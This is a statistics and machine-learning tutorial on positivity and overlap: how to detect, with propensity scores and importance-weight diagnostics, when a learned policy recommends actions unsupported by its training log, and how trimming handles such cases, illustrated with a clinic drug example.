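# Detecting when a learned policy acts outside the support of its training data

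## What it means to act outside the training data

A learned policy is a rule for choosing actions, which an algorithm has fitted to data, usually records of decisions by people or earlier systems. The policy acts outside the support of its training data when it recommends an action that was rarely taken in similar cases, or when it faces a kind of case that the records don't include. The data then don't show how well the policy will do.

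Several fields have run into this problem. In causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of treatments and other interventions, it is called a positivity violation. In offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns a policy from a fixed log without trying anything out, it leads to badly wrong estimates of the value of untried actions. The problem is harder with language models because both the situations and the actions are pieces of text.

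### A running example

Suppose a clinic has logged 1,000 patient visits. At each visit a doctor graded the illness as mild, moderate or severe and prescribed drug A or drug B. A policy trained on the log would give B to everyone.

| Severity | Visits | Got A | Got B | Recovered on B | Share who got B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 500 | 250 | 250 | 200 | 0.5 |
| Moderate | 400 | 380 | 20 | 12 | 0.05 |
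| Severe | 100 | 100 | 0 | no data | 0 |

Severity is the situation, s, and the drug is the action, a. A *policy*, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each situation. The *behaviour policy*, β(a|s), is the one that produced the actions in the data, here the doctors' habits. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020), which is about recommender systems and search engines, calls it the logging policy. A recommender system can store its probabilities as it runs, but doctors don't, so one has to estimate β by counting. Of the 400 moderate patients, 20 got B, so the estimate of β(B|moderate) is 0.05. The *target policy* is the one whose behaviour or value is in question, here π(B|s) = 1 for every s.

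The last column of the table holds the *propensity score* of B, the probability that a patient with given characteristics receives it:

e(s) = β(B|s)

For one characteristic with three levels, the score is just one fraction per level. Computing it from forty measurements per patient requires fitting a model, and the score then reduces all forty to a single number.

The *support* of the data is the set of situations and actions to which the process behind them gives more than zero probability. If p(s) is the probability of situation s, that set is

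{(s, a) : p(s) β(a|s) > 0}

Five of the six combinations in the clinic have turned up in the log. Severe illness treated with B has not. A combination that occurs once in a million visits would still count as supported, which is of little practical use, and so researchers often set a higher bar. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the *ε-support*, the actions that the behaviour policy takes with probability above a threshold ε:

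{a : β(a|s) > ε}

With the same log, drug B is inside the ε-support for moderate patients at ε = 0.01 but outside it at ε = 0.1.

### Positivity

The recovery rate under the proposed policy is an average over the three groups. Write r(s, a) for the recovery rate of patients in situation s on drug a. Then

V(π) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 × r(severe, B) = 0.64 + 0.1 × r(severe, B)

The log supplies every number but the last. (Reading the 0.8 and 0.6 as what B would do for all mild and all moderate patients takes a further assumption, that doctors did not steer the likelier recoverers within a group towards B. That is the problem of confounding, and it can arise with or without gaps in the data.)

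*Positivity*, also called overlap, is the assumption that no such term is missing. Its textbook form requires that every kind of patient could have received every treatment. In the notation of Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods*, the propensity score must stay between c₀ and 1 − c₁ for two positive constants, so that it never touches 0 or 1. A comparison of "everyone on B" with "everyone on A" needs that much. Judging a single policy needs less:

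β(a|s) > 0 whenever π(a|s) > 0, for every situation s that occurs

Positivity is therefore a property of a pair of policies, and the same log can satisfy it for one target policy but not another. "B for everyone" violates it because doctors never gave B to severe patients, while "B for mild and moderate patients, A for severe ones" satisfies it because doctors took every action it requires. Sachdeva and colleagues measure the size of a violation by the *support divergence*, the share of the target policy's choices that the behaviour policy never makes. For "B for everyone" that share is 0.1, the proportion of severe patients.

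Logged data are much less likely to cover a sequence of decisions than a single one. *Intervention treatment distributions that depend on the observed treatment process* states that, at each step, any treatment the new policy might give must also have been possible in the observed data for a patient with the same history. Suppose a moderate patient has five visits, and at each one the doctors independently have a 5% chance of prescribing B. The chance of five prescriptions of B in a row is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. Positivity still holds because that probability is above zero, but the log almost certainly contains no patient with that history.

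Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, trained four reinforcement learning policies on hospital records of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with a treatment decision every four hours. They measured how much information the test records held about each policy as an effective sample size, the number of patients who would provide the same amount of information. It was 2,297 for the doctors' own policy and, on average, 2 to 19 for the learned policies.

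### Structural and random violations

The empty cell in the clinic's table is a *structural* violation if the clinic's guidelines forbid B in severe illness, so that no severe patient could have received it. It is a *random* violation if doctors do occasionally prescribe B to severe patients, but these 100 patients happen to include no such case.

Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, distinguish deterministic from stochastic positivity. Deterministic positivity requires the true probabilities in the population to satisfy Pr(A = a | Z = z) ≥ ε > 0 for every combination z of patient characteristics that occurs. Stochastic positivity requires the corresponding fractions in a sample of n people to all be above zero. A particular sample may lack an action whose true probability is small but positive, whereas every sample will lack an action whose true probability is zero.

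The counts alone cannot show whether a missing action is impossible or just rare. Zivich and colleagues construct a sample in which all 15 members of one group took the treatment, and describe two populations that could have produced it. In one, people in that group cannot go untreated. In the other, each has a 1% chance of going untreated, so all 15 members of a sample will be treated 86% of the time. The clinic's 100 severe patients, none of whom received B, narrow the possibilities only a little. If doctors gave B to 1% of severe cases, there would still be a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of the 100 received it. The true rate would have to be about 3% for that chance to fall to 5%.

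Random and structural gaps have different remedies. More visits to the same clinic will eventually fill a random gap, at least where patients fall into a modest number of groups, but they will never fill a structural one. To get an answer in that case, an analyst has to find other data, ask about a different policy or make an assumption.

Structural gaps are common in medicine because guidelines create them by design. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, gives the example of patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke, who are generally not eligible for clot-dissolving drugs. Zivich and colleagues give a less clear-cut example, penicillin for people who are allergic to it. The probability of treatment is not exactly zero, because medical mistakes happen, but they still count the violation as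 structural. Cases like this are a good reason to use a threshold ε rather than zero.

Sources disagree about whether positivity can be tested. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* states that positivity is the only one of the three standard assumptions behind causal estimates that can be checked directly against the data. Liu and colleagues write that it is not directly testable. Most of the disagreement goes away when the two kinds of violation are separated. Counting can reveal a gap in the sample, but someone who knows the clinic has to explain why the gap exists.

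Even counting cases soon becomes impractical. Hofstede (2026), in *Positivity Sized-Up Effectively*, imagines a study of a social benefit programme with seven coarse background variables, such as income in three bands and age in five. These variables have 4,320 possible combinations, so observing each one both with and without the benefit takes at least 8,640 people. If age is treated as continuous, no finite sample is enough. Every practical check therefore relies on some model of which cases resemble each other.

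### Three events that look alike

A policy can go wrong after deployment for reasons that people tend to lump together as "distribution shift". It helps to split the process behind the data into factors, as Hofstede does. With y for the outcome,

p(s, a, y) = p(s) × β(a|s) × p(y|s, a)

and any of the three factors can differ between the log and the world in which the policy acts.

*An unfamiliar situation.* A pregnant patient comes to the clinic, and the log contains no pregnant patients. Neither drug has a record for her.

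A policy can take an unfamiliar action in a familiar situation. Suppose it prescribes treatment B for a severely ill patient. The clinic has seen 100 such patients and knows how they fare on treatment A. Only the combination of severe illness and treatment B is new.

The outcome of a familiar pair can change. A patient with a mild infection gets treatment B, as 250 others did, but the infection has since become resistant and the recovery rate has dropped from 80% to 50%.

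Only the unfamiliar situation and the unfamiliar action are failures of support, and they need different detectors. A monitor that compares incoming patients with past ones would flag the pregnant patient but not the severe one, because severe patients resemble those already in the log. Detecting the prescription of B requires comparing the action with β(a|s). Neither comparison would detect the resistant infection, since the patient and the drug both match the log, so detecting it requires new outcome data.

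A change in frequency alone is not a support failure. If moderate cases double in winter, the average recovery rate will change, but every combination that had data before still has data.

In sequential problems, an unfamiliar action can also lead to an unfamiliar state. A severely ill patient who has spent three days on B may be in a condition that no patient on A ever reached. *POLAR* (2025), a method for learning courses of treatment from medical records, is motivated by the problem that a learned policy may encounter new states, new actions or both.

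### Why the model still returns a number

A model fitted to the clinic's B patients will predict a recovery rate for severe patients on B, even though the data include no such patients. A straight line through the observed rates of 80% for mild patients and 60% for moderate patients predicts 40% for severe patients. A logistic regression, which fits a straight line in log-odds, predicts 36%. A decision tree that separates mild patients from all others groups severe patients with moderate ones and predicts 60%. All three models reproduce the observed rates exactly and differ only where there are no data. Their predictions there are *extrapolations*, which depend on the shape of the model.

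Error bars are a poor warning that a policy is acting outside its training data. The tree's 60% estimate has a standard error of 11 percentage points, the same as for moderate patients, because the tree treats the two groups as one. With a hundred times as many visits in the same proportions, the standard error would fall to about one point, but the three models would still disagree as much. *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption* (Petersen, Porter and colleagues, 2010) states the general point that sparse data of this kind can increase bias with or without an increase in variance.

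Flexible methods also make assumptions, but these are harder to see. Zivich and colleagues consider using a random forest, an average of many decision trees, to estimate the propensities in their sample with the empty cell. If the software is set to require at least 10 people in each leaf of a tree, the forest gives probabilities close to those of a logistic regression, and the analyst does not notice the gap. If the minimum is five, the forest can return a probability of zero, in which case the calculation fails and the analyst notices the gap.

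The usual safeguard in machine learning is to test a model on data held back from training. It fails here for a simple reason. Let ℓ(s, a) be the model's average error on a combination. The two quantities of interest are

held-out error = Σ p(s) β(a|s) ℓ(s, a)

error in use = Σ p(s) π(a|s) ℓ(s, a)

Severe patients on B have weight 0.1 × 0 = 0 in the held-out error and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 in use, so the three models above would get identical test scores however large the test set. Moderate patients on B have weight 0.02 in the held-out error and 0.4 in use, so a model can be quite wrong about them and still score well.

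Splitting the log differently does not solve this problem. Ter-Minassian, Szlak and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hierarchical Bias-Driven Stratification for Interpretable Causal Effect Estimation* that each person receives one treatment at a time, so the outcome under the other is never recorded. We can use mild patients on B to estimate how a mild patient on A would have done on B, but a severe patient has no such counterpart.

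Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, encountered this problem in records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis. Their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the very sickest. Doctors had treated most of those patients aggressively, and many had died anyway. The records held no comparable patients who went untreated, and the algorithm rated withholding treatment above the treatments with poor recorded outcomes. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) reports the same mechanism in other sepsis research, where common treatments had consistently low rewards and rarer ones had high but noisy estimates.

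Gottesman and colleagues built a second model from the same records to estimate the learned policy's value, but it did not reveal the mistake. It scored the learned policy at around 70, on a scale where the doctors' policy scored about 30 and a score of 50 already meant that nobody died.

### No evidence is not bad evidence

Giving B to severe patients is outside the support, so the data don't show whether it helps or harms them. An analyst can easily mistake this lack of data for evidence of either. Suppose an analyst estimates the value of "B for everyone" by scaling up the recorded B patients to the size of their groups and adding up their scores. If a recovery scores 1 and any other outcome scores 0, the estimate is 0.64 per patient, which assumes that no severe patient recovers. If a recovery scores 0 and any other outcome scores −1, the same log gives −0.26, a recovery rate of 74%,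 which assumes that every severe patient recovers. The assumptions differ because severe patients contribute zero to both totals, and zero is the worst score in the first case but the best in the second.

Sachdeva and colleagues show that actions without support can mislead a learning algorithm even with unlimited data. In their example, where rewards run from −1 to 0, a policy with a true value of −0.7 can look as good as one worth −0.1 if at least 60% of its choices fall on unsupported actions. Banning unsupported actions outright can cause the opposite mistake. If the doctors never tried the best action for some patients, no permitted policy can choose it.

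The log looks the same whatever the reason for the gap, but knowing the reason might help predict how B would affect severe patients. If the clinic's doctors withheld B from these patients because it had damaged kidneys in an earlier trial, the proposed policy is dangerous. If they withheld it because it was expensive, or because the senior physician had always used A, B might be the better drug.

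## Checking overlap with propensity scores and importance weights

The gap in the clinic's log is easy to see because the table has only three rows. Nobody can draw up such a table with forty measurements per patient, so analysts first choose the variables that define a situation and estimate the propensity score. They then compare its distribution between the treatment groups, locate the cases that have no counterpart, and compute how much weight the target policy puts on each recorded case.

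### Choosing the variables

The list should include everything that influenced both the doctors' choice of drug and the patients' recovery, as severity did. If an analyst leaves severity out, every patient gets a propensity score of 0.27, because doctors prescribed B at 270 of the 1,000 visits. Overlap then looks perfect, but only because the variable on which it fails is missing. The estimated recovery rate for "B for everyone" is the raw rate among B patients, 212/270 = 0.785. But the value of that policy is 0.64 + 0.1 × r(severe, B), which can't exceed 0.74 even if B cures every severe patient.

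Adding variables can also reduce overlap. Suppose the pharmacy ran out of B on some days. Including the day's stock as a variable would then produce propensity scores of exactly 0, although stock does not affect whether a patient recovers on a given drug. Statisticians call such a variable an instrumental variable. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, cite the standard advice to leave these variables out, since they damage overlap without removing any confounding.

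### Estimating the score and comparing the groups

Counting is enough for the clinic. With more variables, analysts fit a model that predicts the drug from the patient's characteristics, most often a logistic regression:

e(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)))

Liu and colleagues note that epidemiologists often prefer logistic regression because it is easy to interpret, while random forests and gradient boosting suit large data sets with complicated relationships.

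The choice of model affects whether the gap is visible at all. These are the scores that three methods would give the clinic's patients, with severity coded as 0, 1 and 2 for the regression:

| Method | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Logistic regression | 0.50 | 0.049 | 0.003 |
| Tree that splits mild from the rest | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The regression estimates a small positive probability for an empty cell, but a threshold of ε = 0.01 would still flag it. The gap does not show up at all in the tree's estimates, because the tree pools the severe patients with the moderate ones.

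The usual next step is to plot a histogram of the scores for each treatment group on the same axis. With the counted scores, the B group has 250 patients at 0.5 and 20 at 0.05. The A group has 250 at 0.5, 380 at 0.05 and 100 at 0, where the B group has nobody. Both ends of the axis matter when comparing the two drugs, but only the low end matters for "B for everyone", because patients whom the doctors always gave B would have a score of 1 and cause no difficulty.

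A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the propensity distributions is a poor substitute for the plot, because it is a poor guide to whether any cell is empty. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) suggests the test as a quick check of common support. The test statistic is the largest vertical distance between two cumulative distributions. It is 0.58 between the clinic's A and B groups, and still 0.53 after we remove the severe patients, who account for the whole violation. The statistic mostly reflects the doctors' habit of giving B to mild patients, which weighting can correct.

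*Testing Limited Overlap* (Ma, Sasaki and Wang, 2022) presents a test for whether low propensity scores make the population average of 1/e infinite, where e is the score. Weighting methods multiply each treated patient's outcome by 1/e, and if that average is infinite, the usual standard errors and confidence intervals are no longer valid. Scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 are exactly on the borderline. Their average of 1/e is infinite, but it would be finite if scores near zero were any rarer.

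The null hypothesis is that the average is infinite. Rejecting it is therefore the reassuring result, and the analyst presumes poor overlap until the data show otherwise. The test works as follows:

1. Take the k smallest estimated scores and invert them.
2. Rescale the inverses so that the largest becomes 1 and the smallest 0. The values 20, 19, 17 and 15 become 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0, while 1,000, 100, 50 and 20 become 1, 0.08, 0.03 and 0.
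3. Compare how well a light tail and a heavy tail explain the spacing. A single value that dwarfs the others, as in the second set, is typical of a heavy tail, where the average of 1/e is infinite.
4. Reject the null hypothesis if the light tail explains the spacing sufficiently better.

Using only the k most extreme scores keeps ordinary patients from influencing a conclusion about the tail. A larger k gives the test more power but includes more of those patients, so Ma and colleagues recommend reporting results for several values of k.

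They applied the test to two well-known data sets. One combines 185 participants in an American job-training programme with 2,490 people from a household survey. The test did not reject the null hypothesis at the low end of the scores. The other data set covers 5,735 hospital patients, some of whom had a catheter placed in the heart, and includes 72 background variables. Its estimated scores range from almost 0 to almost 1, and earlier researchers had proposed dropping the extremes, but the test rejected the null hypothesis in nearly every version. Standard methods may therefore still work when some scores are close to 0 or 1, as long as there are few enough of them.

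A failure to reject is weaker evidence, since the test may have lacked power. The test also requires the estimated scores to be accurate in relative terms, even the smallest ones, which depend most on the shape of the fitted model. It isn't designed for a log like the clinic's, where the scores jump from 0.05 to 0 instead of approaching 0 gradually.

### Finding the cases that fail

A histogram can show that some patients have no counterparts, but not which patients they are. *Positivity Validation Detection and Explainability via Zero Fraction Multi-Hypothesis Testing* (Wolf, Shabat and Shteingart, 2021) describes an automatic way to identify them. The method first sorts the scores into 100 bins of equal width and picks out every bin that contains patients from only one treatment group. It then tests whether the difference in each of these bins could be due to chance, correcting for the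 number of tests.

The patients in the remaining bins are labeled "violations", and a decision tree learns to separate them from other patients who received the same treatment. Pruning keeps the tree short, and a branch stops growing once 90% of its members are violations or it holds less than 1% of all violations. Each path through the tree becomes a rule such as "age is greater than 60". In the clinic, the bin at zero holds 100 of the 730 patients on A and none of the 270 on B, and the resulting rule is "severity is severe".

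Wolf and colleagues tried the method on a software company's email campaign. From the group that had received the email, they deleted everyone whose profile was 1,500 to 1,800 days old and whose last email had come less than 50 days earlier. The method found the gap and recovered the rule behind it. This is a single demonstration with a gap that the researchers created, and they used a sharp rule on two variables, which is the kind a decision tree can express.

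The significance test compares the two groups' shares of a bin, so a significant result means only that B is much rarer there than A, which a low propensity score already implies. The test is meant to pick out structural violations rather than accidents of a small sample, but it would still report a violation if doctors occasionally give B to severe patients and happened not to give it to any of these 100. The method can also miss a gap when severe patients share a bin with other people who have similar scores, some of whom received B, because the bin then isn't empty. The readable rule is still useful, because an analyst can take it to a doctor and ask why no such patient ever got B.

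### Weighting the log

The last step brings in the target policy. The *importance weight* of a recorded case is the target policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the behaviour policy's probability of it:

w = π(a|s) / β(a|s)

A patient with a weight of 20 stands in for 20 similar patients, 19 of whom got something else. For "B for everyone" the clinic's weights are:

| Recorded cases | Number | Weight | Sum of weights | Sum of squared weights |
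|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, on B | 250 | 1/0.5 = 2 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Moderate, on B | 20 | 1/0.05 = 20 | 400 | 8,000 |
| Any severity, on A | 730 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 900 | 9,000 |

There are two common ways to turn the weights into an estimate of the policy's recovery rate. The plain estimate divides the weighted number of recoveries by the number of visits:

(200 × 2 + 12 × 20) / 1,000 = 0.64

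The self-normalised estimate divides by the sum of the weights:

(200 × 2 + 12 × 20) / 900 = 0.711

All 100 severe patients took A, which the target policy never prescribes, so they have zero weight, and there are no severe patients on B to represent them. The plain estimate still includes them in its denominator and so, as before, counts them all as failures. The self-normalised estimate leaves them out of both the numerator and the denominator, which in effect assumes they would recover at the average rate of everyone else. Nothing in either estimate shows that the outcomes for a tenth of the patients are assumed.

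The effective sample size, the usual measure of how far to trust such an estimate, doesn't show it either:

ESS = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 900² / 9,000 = 90

The 270 patients on B are worth about 90 equally weighted ones, which is their effective sample size (ESS), because 20 moderate patients carry 44% of the total weight. The low ESS is a useful warning about moderate patients, but it would be the same however many severe patients the log contained, even if there were none.

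The gap does show up in the mean weight, which is 900/1,000 = 0.9. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the expected mean weight and the support divergence add up to 1. The missing 0.1 is the share of the target policy's choices that the doctors never made. Computing the mean weight requires only the probabilities of the actions that were taken, so a company that logs those probabilities can run the check even if it cannot reconstruct the old system.

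*Control Variate Diagnostics for Detecting Problems in Logged Bandit Feedback* (London and Joachims, 2022) turns this into a statistical test. The test computes the mean weight for a simple target policy, which either picks actions uniformly at random or always picks the same action, and raises an alarm if the mean differs from 1 by more than chance would explain. In the clinic, the uniform policy has a mean weight of 0.95 and "always B" has 0.9, so "always B" gives the clearer signal. On simulated logs of 100,000 records with ten actions, both versions almost always detected the problem when the rarest action was unavailable in at least 10% of records, but missed it more often as that share fell. The same-action version, which tests each action in turn, was slightly more sensitive but raised more false alarms as the number of actions grew.

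The clinic's log is much smaller, so if the clinic had recorded its doctors' true probabilities, the mean weight would have a standard error of about 0.09, and a value of 0.9 would not be unusual. A shortfall of 0.1 would be statistically significant at the 99% level only after about 5,400 visits. Estimating the probabilities by counting within each severity group removes this noise, because the mean weight is then exactly the share of patients in groups where someone received B.

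However, the mean-weight check can miss a confounder when the propensities are estimated. *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) shows that if an analyst estimates them from the log and overlooks a confounder, the expected mean weight is still 1 for any target policy. For the analyst who ignored severity, each of the 270 patients on B gets a weight of 1/0.27, so the mean weight is 1 and ESS rises from 90 to 270. Both diagnostics look better than in the correct analysis, yet the estimate is the impossible 0.785. The tree that pooled moderate and severe patients also gives a mean weight of 1. London and Joachims point out that the check also fails when the target policy closely imitates the logged one, because all the weights are then close to 1 whatever is wrong with the data.

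*Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) combines ESS, confidence intervals and the mean weight, and discards estimates that fail these checks. All three agreed in its worked example because the target policy moved further and further from the logged one. In the clinic, however, the diagnostics detect different problems, since the mean weight reveals the empty cell and ESS reveals the heavy reliance on 20 people.

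Dutta, Liu and Tang, in *Clarifying Uncertainty Quantification in Off-Policy Evaluation*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argue that researchers read far too much into ESS. It is an approximation designed for the self-normalised estimate, and even there it ignores how much the outcomes vary. The clinic's self-normalised estimate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If B cured every moderate patient, the error would fall to about 1.4 points, but the weights would be the same and ESS would still be 90. For evaluation methods that rely wholly or partly on a fitted model of the outcomes, ESS doesn't describe the error at all, so it can't be used to compare them with weighting methods. (Logs of language-model outputs strain it further, because each response is one of an enormous number of possible texts.)

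Dutta and colleagues prefer confidence intervals, whose width anyone can report and whose coverage researchers can check in simulations where the true value is known. Intervals measure sampling error better, but like other error bars they don't reflect missing support. With 100,000 visits, the 95% interval around the self-normalised estimate would run from about 0.70 to 0.72, while the true value could be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.74.

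### More variables, less overlap

The clinic's example has one variable. Analysts usually want many more, because any they leave out could be a hidden confounder. But each added variable also makes it easier to predict which treatment a patient got, and the more accurate that prediction is, the less the treatment groups overlap.

Small differences in many features can combine to push propensity scores close to 0 or 1. Suppose half of all patients get each drug, and 55% of those on B have a certain feature, compared with 45% of those on A. A patient with the feature is 0.55/0.45 = 1.22 times as likely to be on B as on A. With 11 independent features of this kind, a patient who has all of them has odds of about 9 to 1 of being on B, or a propensity score just above 0.9. With 100 such features, nearly half of all patients have scores below 0.1 or above 0.9, even though each feature alone only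 weakly predicts the drug.

D'Amour and colleagues prove a general limit. *Strict overlap* means that every propensity score lies between η and 1 − η for some fixed η above zero. If it holds, the two treatment groups can't differ much on average. With p variables, and half of the patients on each treatment,

average difference in means ≤ √(1/(η(1 − η)) − 4) × √(λ/p)

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the variables' covariance matrix within a treatment group, using the smaller of the two groups' values. It is large when the variables are strongly correlated. If the variables are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 1, λ is 1, and with η = 0.1 the average difference can be at most 0.84 standard deviations for 10 variables, 0.27 for 100 and 0.08 for 1,000. As the number of such variables grows, the groups must become almost perfectly balanced on the average variable, as in a randomised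 trial. The bound applies to the whole population, so collecting more patients doesn't relax it.

The bound is also loose, so a data set that satisfies it may still have poor overlap. In the example above, strict overlap with η = 0.1 fails at 11 features, but the bound doesn't rule it out until there are about 180. For normally distributed variables, no bound is needed to rule out strict overlap, because any difference in means produces some scores arbitrarily close to 0 or 1.

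The limit doesn't tighten, however, if λ grows along with p, as it does when forty laboratory values all track one underlying illness. Strict overlap can also hold with any number of variables if the doctors' choice depended on only a few of them, or on a hidden category such as the type of ward. These are assumptions about how the doctors decided, and an analyst has to defend them on medical grounds.

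D'Amour and colleagues also show that accurate prediction of treatment is a warning sign of poor overlap. If the best possible classifier gets the treatment wrong in a fraction R of cases, then at most R/α of the cases can have propensity scores between α and 1 − α. For example, if a model predicts who receives the drug with 2% error on held-out patients, the best classifier's error is at most 2%. At most 0.02/0.1 = 20% of patients can then have scores between 0.1 and 0.9, so an analyst who dropped everyone outside that range would lose at least 80% of the data.

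### When the text contains the treatment

This problem is most extreme with text. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether polite emails get faster replies than rude ones. Topic and writing quality may affect both the tone and the reply, so the researcher might adjust for the whole text to account for them. The whole text also includes the tone, so given the exact words, the probability that an email is polite is either 0 or 1, and overlap fails for every email. The same thing would happen if the clinic included the name of the dispensed drug among the patient's characteristics.

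Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, call the violation apparent because people can write about the same topic in either tone. They replace the text with a summary that keeps what matters for the outcome and drops what only reveals the treatment. A language model uses each text to predict two outcomes, one for a polite version and one for a rude version. The researcher then estimates the propensity score from those two predictions alone and combines the scores with the predictions to estimate the effect. The approach assumes that either tone remains possible once the confounding content is fixed, and that readers perceive the tone the writer intended.

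A test of the new method used 10,685 Amazon music reviews with simulated outcomes, so the true effect was known. A simpler method, which uses the outcome predictions without a propensity score, gave 95% confidence intervals that contained the true effect at most 2% of the time. The new method's intervals contained it 57% to 87% of the time, a large improvement but still well short of 95%. Its average error was also smaller in seven of the eight settings. In real complaints to an American financial regulator, polite complaints appeared about 4 percentage points less likely to get a timely response before adjustment. After adjustment, they were 20 points more likely to get one.

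Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, found that such summaries can still contain information about the treatment. They used Amazon reviews of health products, with positive or negative wording as the treatment. Under Gui and Veitch's method, only 2% to 6% of reviews had propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9. Neubrander and colleagues instead masked the words that define the treatment, such as "loved" and "hated", before the model learned its representation, and 87% to 98% of reviews then had scores in that range. Part of this increase comes from their training procedure, which also penalises scores outside the range, with a target of 90% inside it. Better evidence for their method is that its estimates of the effect had the lowest mean squared error in three of four settings.

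Another of their experiments shows why good overlap can't be the only goal. They simulated documents as mixtures of topics, two of which defined the treatment. When the model used all the topics, 99.98% of documents had scores outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9. Deleting the treatment words reduced this to 1.7% and cut the mean squared error of the weighted estimate by about four-fifths. They also tried LEACE, which removes all linear traces of a chosen concept from a representation. It produced almost no extreme scores, but the estimated effect was as wrong as with no adjustment. The topics influenced both the treatment and the outcome, so when LEACE removed everything that predicted the treatment, it also removed the confounders.

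Neubrander and colleagues prove that masking preserves overlap if the remaining text carries no information about the treatment beyond what the confounders explain. Deleting words from a word count comes close to meeting this condition when the researcher has a full list of the words that matter. For a language model, they replace the words with blank markers to keep the sentence structure. The guarantee then no longer holds, because the number and position of the blanks may reveal the treatment. However, they show that overlap shrinks gradually as more of this information leaks, rather than collapsing as it does with unmasked text. Many properties of text, such as confidence or sarcasm, have no complete word list.

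## Dropping or down-weighting cases with too little data

When a check shows that some patients have few or no counterparts on drug B, an analyst can drop them, give them less weight, or evaluate a less sweeping policy than "B for everyone". Each option makes the estimate more stable but changes what it describes.

### Trimming

*Trimming* removes every case whose propensity score is below a cut-off α or above 1 − α. The analyst then estimates the recovery rate on B from the remaining patients, who all had a reasonable chance of getting either drug:

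E[ r(s, B) | α ≤ e(s) ≤ 1 − α ]

At α = 0.1, only the 500 mild patients remain, and the estimate is 0.80. At α = 0.01, the 400 moderate patients also remain, and the estimate is (500 × 0.8 + 400 × 0.6)/900 = 0.711. This equals the earlier self-normalised estimate, but trimming makes the omission of severe patients explicit.

Neither number is biased for the group it describes. Bias enters when someone reads it as the recovery rate of all 1,000 patients:

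bias = share dropped × (recovery rate of those kept − recovery rate of those dropped)

If B cured 40% of severe patients, 0.711 would be about 3 percentage points too high. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) similarly analyses the bias from cut-offs by splitting the average effect into a part with overlap and a part without.

A sharp cut-off has a technical drawback. The scores are estimates, so refitting the model on slightly different data can move a patient from 0.101 to 0.099 and out of the study. Yang and Ding (2017), in *Asymptotic causal inference with observational studies trimmed by the estimated propensity scores*, replace the cut-off with a steep slope. In their *smooth trimming*, each patient counts with weight

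Φ((e − α)/b) × Φ((1 − α − e)/b)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and b sets the width of the slope. With α = 0.1 and b = 0.0001, a patient with a score of 0.0999 gets a weight of 0.16, one at 0.1 gets 0.5, and one at 0.1001 gets 0.84. The moderate patients, at 0.05, still get practically zero. The question is almost the same as in ordinary trimming, but the analyst can now use standard methods to include the uncertainty about who belongs in the study. A smaller b brings the answer closer to the trimmed population's but makes it more variable, so Yang and Ding recommend trying several values.

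In their simulations, smoothing reduced the variance only slightly. Using a wrong propensity model harmed the estimates far more than smoothing helped. In one simulation with a wrong model, the true effect in the target population was 5.96, but both kinds of trimming gave average estimates of about 9.

### Where the 0.1 rule comes from

The usual cut-off of 0.1 comes from Crump, Hotz and colleagues, who asked which subset of patients allows the most precise estimate of the average difference between two treatments. Their working paper, *Moving the Goalposts* (2006), became *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects* (2009).

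Suppose that outcomes have the same variance v in every group and on both drugs. In a group of n patients with score e, ne patients got B and n(1 − e) got A. The variance of the estimated difference between the drugs is

v/(ne) + v/(n(1 − e)) = (v/n) × k, where k = 1/(e(1 − e))

The factor k is 4 for a score of 0.5, about 11 for 0.1 and about 101 for 0.01. If the analyst keeps m patients from various groups, the variance of the overall average is

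v × (sum of k over the m patients) / m²

Dropping a patient with a large k reduces the sum but also reduces m. To find the point where these effects balance, let k̄ be the average of k among the m patients and add one more. The variance falls if

(m k̄ + k) / (m + 1)² < m k̄ / m²

which simplifies to k < k̄ (2 + 1/m). In a large sample, an extra patient therefore helps if their k is less than twice the average. The best cut-off satisfies

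1/(α(1 − α)) = 2 × average of 1/(e(1 − e)) among the patients kept

The average depends on α, so the analyst solves the equation numerically. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the solution is α = 0.102. Crump and colleagues repeated the calculation for a range of Beta distributions, a family of curves between 0 and 1. In these cases, a fixed cut-off of 0.1 always gave a variance within 4% of the optimum, while 0.01 could be considerably worse. For some distributions, optimal trimming cut the variance to a tenth of its untrimmed value.

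The rule is therefore an approximation for one problem, and the best cut-off can be quite different in others:

- No trimming is needed if the largest k is at most twice the average. Since k is never below 4, this is always true when every score lies between 0.15 and 0.85.
- In the job-training data from the previous section, where most people in the survey had almost no chance of being trainees, the optimum was 0.066. It kept 312 of the 2,675 people.
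- For the average effect on people who received the treatment, only high scores are a problem. The best rule for the job-training data dropped scores above 0.73.
- The value of a single policy such as "B for everyone" depends only on outcomes under B, so 1/e takes the place of k. With evenly spread scores, the same algebra then gives a cut-off of about 0.285.

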